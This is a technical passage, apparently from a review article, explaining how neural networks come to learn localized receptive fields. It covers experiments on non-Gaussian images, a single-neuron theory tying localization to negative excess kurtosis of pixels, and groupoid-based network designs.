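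The researchers made each image by drawing a smooth random pattern from a Gaussian distribution and passing each pixel through a function that levels off at high and low values. A setting called the gain controls how strongly the function levels off. At high gain, most pixels end up near one of two values, so the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp edges. The network had to distinguish two classes of images, whose correlations extended over about 10% and 20% of the image's width.

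Ingrosso and Goldt measured localization with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a neuron's weights:

IPR = Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 for a one-hot vector, 1/25 for equal weights on a 5×5 block, and about 0.002 for a plane wave over all 784 pixels.

A network with 100 hidden neurons classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its neurons, those that detected the long-range correlations, had become localized. The others had weights that combined a few high-frequency waves.

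A second experiment used Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance within each class as the originals. These images look blurred because they lack sharp edges. The network did only slightly worse, but none of its neurons became localized. Their weights were combinations of a few waves, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. The symmetry, pairwise correlations, architecture and training method were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from statistics that involve more than two pixels.

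In a one-dimensional version with 100 inputs and 301 neurons, the localized filters were approximately shifted copies of one pattern and covered all positions. Convolutional networks trained on the same task learned very similar filters. The shape stayed the same when the researchers varied the window from 9 to 59 pixels, so the window does not determine the size of the filter in this task.

Early in training, the network's error on the sharp images matched a theory that treats them as Gaussian. The match broke down at about the time the weights began to localize, which suggests that the network learned from pairwise correlations first and from higher-order statistics later. Higher-order structure can also take far more data to find. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction among d dimensions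 in a simple artificial data set. Any efficient algorithm needs at least on the order of d². On ImageNet patches, on the order of d² samples was enough for FastICA, probably because photographs are so strongly non-Gaussian.

To isolate the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt simplified the problem to one neuron with a cubic activation function. Two terms drive its weights. One depends only on the covariance, and the other depends on the fourth-order cumulant, an array that records how sets of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply. This array is zero for Gaussian data. The weights did not localize at any gain without the cumulant term, but when it was included they became more localized as the gain rose. The array can be broken down into contributions from single vectors, much as a matrix can be into eigenvectors. At high gain the leading vectors were themselves localized,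 and their width closely tracked the width of the neuron's filter.

The result does not carry over directly to photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification do not develop localized, shifted filters unless researchers add weight pruning or special penalties.

### How a single neuron becomes localized

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, identified which property of the data matters in this task. They analyzed a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error to output 1 for inputs with long-range correlations and 0 for the others. They assumed that the data are shift-symmetric, that x and −x are equally likely, and that distant pixels are almost independent. For simplicity, let each pixel have a variance of 1.

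The squared error has two parts that depend on the weights w. One is the average squared output. Because x and −x are equally likely, this is half the average of (w·x)², which depends only on the covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁ of the two classes. The other falls as the output on class 1 rises. During training, it changes weight i in proportion to the average of xᵢ·1(w·x > 0) over that class, where the second factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

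To calculate this average, first hold xᵢ fixed. The sum w·x still contains many nearly independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian as long as no few weights dominate. Lufkin and colleagues also assume that fixing xᵢ shifts the average of the other pixels in proportion to xᵢ, and changes their covariance by an amount that does not depend on its value. The probability that the neuron is active then depends only on xᵢ and on aᵢ, the correlation between pixel i and the whole sum w·x in class 1. Averaging over xᵢ gives the equation for training, in which τ is the learning rate:

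(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, with a = Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)

The function φ acts on each entry of a separately:

φ(aᵢ) = E[X · erf(X aᵢ / √(2(1 − aᵢ²)))]

Here X is the value of a single pixel, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. So apart from the covariances, the data enter only through the distribution of one pixel. For small a,

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · (a − κa³/6)

where κ is the excess kurtosis of that pixel.

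Since pixels are correlated mainly with their neighbors, aᵢ is large where the weights around position i are large and have the same sign. If κ is negative, φ rises more than proportionally with a. For pixels that are always 1 or −1, doubling a from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies φ by 2.2. Regions with slightly larger weights therefore outgrow the others, while the other term in the equation limits the overall size of the weights, and a single bump results. If κ is positive, φ rises less than proportionally, so no region can outgrow the others in this way.

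The growth of the bump resembles the competition in He and colleagues' analysis of group composition, except that positions compete instead of frequencies.

For Gaussian pixels, φ is exactly linear. The remaining matrices are circulant, so they do not mix frequencies. The weights can stop changing only if the ratio between the eigenvalues of Σ₀ and Σ₁ is the same at every frequency still present. Normally each frequency has a different ratio, so only one remains and the weights form a sinusoid. Lufkin and colleagues prove this for all elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids. Some of these are far from Gaussian, so non-Gaussian data do not guarantee localized filters.

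### Tests of the kurtosis condition

The prediction is that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis of the pixels leads to localized weights and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis does not. Near zero, the approximation is too crude to settle the matter. Lufkin and colleagues trained single neurons on two adjustable families of data, with 30 random starts for each setting. The IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to zero when it was positive. They also tried larger networks and ICA:

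| Method | Excess kurtosis of a pixel | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, output weights fixed | −0.93 | Localized |
| 10 neurons, output weights fixed | 3.28 | Slow waves |
| 10 neurons, all weights trained | −1.17 | Some localized, some slow waves |
| 10 neurons, all weights trained | 3.28 | Fast waves |
| ICA | 7.66 | Localized |

The mixed result in the third row is a partial failure. The researchers attribute it to the trained output weights, which change the effective variance in the formula for φ.

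The derivation assumes that no small group of weights dominates, so it no longer holds once a bump forms. It still predicted the bump's exact position in 26 of 28 runs with pixels of 1 and −1, but was far off in the other two. As predicted for elliptical data, the weights matched a sinusoid (or a constant) for three such distributions, with errors of 4% to 10%. One of these distributions gave the neuron inputs with infinite kurtosis.

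It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs. Lufkin and colleagues did not test their theory on them, and their neurons do not develop the oriented stripes of Gabor filters. When filters localized on Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images, the excess kurtosis of the neurons' summed inputs fell below zero, but it rose in the networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that networks trained on photographs may localize for a different reason, though it does not contradict the theory, whose condition concerns single pixels rather than filter outputs.

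### What the symmetry leaves open

A full set of shifted copies of a localized filter respects the shift symmetry even though no single filter does, as with the blocks in Agrawal and Ostrowski's classification. In Lufkin and colleagues' model, symmetry makes every position for the bump equally good, so the random starting weights determine where it forms.

The symmetry therefore implies that if one filter is useful, its shifted copies are equally useful, but it does not determine the filter's shape. Symmetry was enough to predict waves in word embeddings because they depend only on pairwise statistics. When higher-order statistics affect learning, the result also depends on those statistics and on how the learner uses them. From data with positive excess kurtosis, ICA learned localized filters, while Lufkin and colleagues' neurons learned waves. Photographs can also lead to either result,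 since Sanborn and colleagues' shift-invariant network learned full waves from them.

*SymmetryLens* (2024) treats locality as a separate property of image data, alongside translation symmetry. The two are connected because "local" has meaning only relative to some set of transformations. The paper uses this connection to discover unknown symmetries by looking for transformations along which the data are local. In one example, the hidden symmetry shifts frequencies instead of positions, and the learned filters are essentially sine waves, which are local in frequency but extend over all positions.

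### From groups to groupoids

Marchetti and colleagues' invariance theorem does not cover localized filters, because a windowed wave is not a representation of a group. They suspect that replacing groups with groupoids could extend the theory, but leave this to future work.

A groupoid consists of a set of objects and a set of reversible arrows between them. Two arrows can be combined only if the second starts where the first ends. A group is the special case with a single object, where any two arrows can be combined. Groupoids can describe partial symmetries, such as a shift of three pixels to the right, which keeps most pixels of a photograph inside the frame but not those in the last three columns.

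Later work has used groupoids to design networks, not to explain what ordinary networks learn. *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Astwood, 2026) defines convolutional layers for smooth groupoids. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) studies rectangular images, where a groupoid distinguishes the interior from the edges and corners. It determines every linear layer that respects a given set of partial symmetries.

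Ibort and colleagues tested their design on the Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, using a 16×12 grid. The groupoid network had about a quarter of the error of an ordinary convolutional network with a similar number of weights. The ordinary networks did not learn the partial rotations or the reflections of the whole rectangle by themselves, although the correct solution respects those reflections. This is evidence from one task, but it does not support the idea that training leads networks to partial symmetries.

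Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment poses a more basic problem for the proposal. Their images wrap around, so every shift is a complete symmetry and there are no boundaries for a groupoid to describe, yet localized filters appeared. The sharp images and their Gaussian counterparts also have the same shift symmetries, and therefore the same groupoid of shifts, but they led to different filters. A theory that used only this groupoid could not predict which of them produces localized filters.
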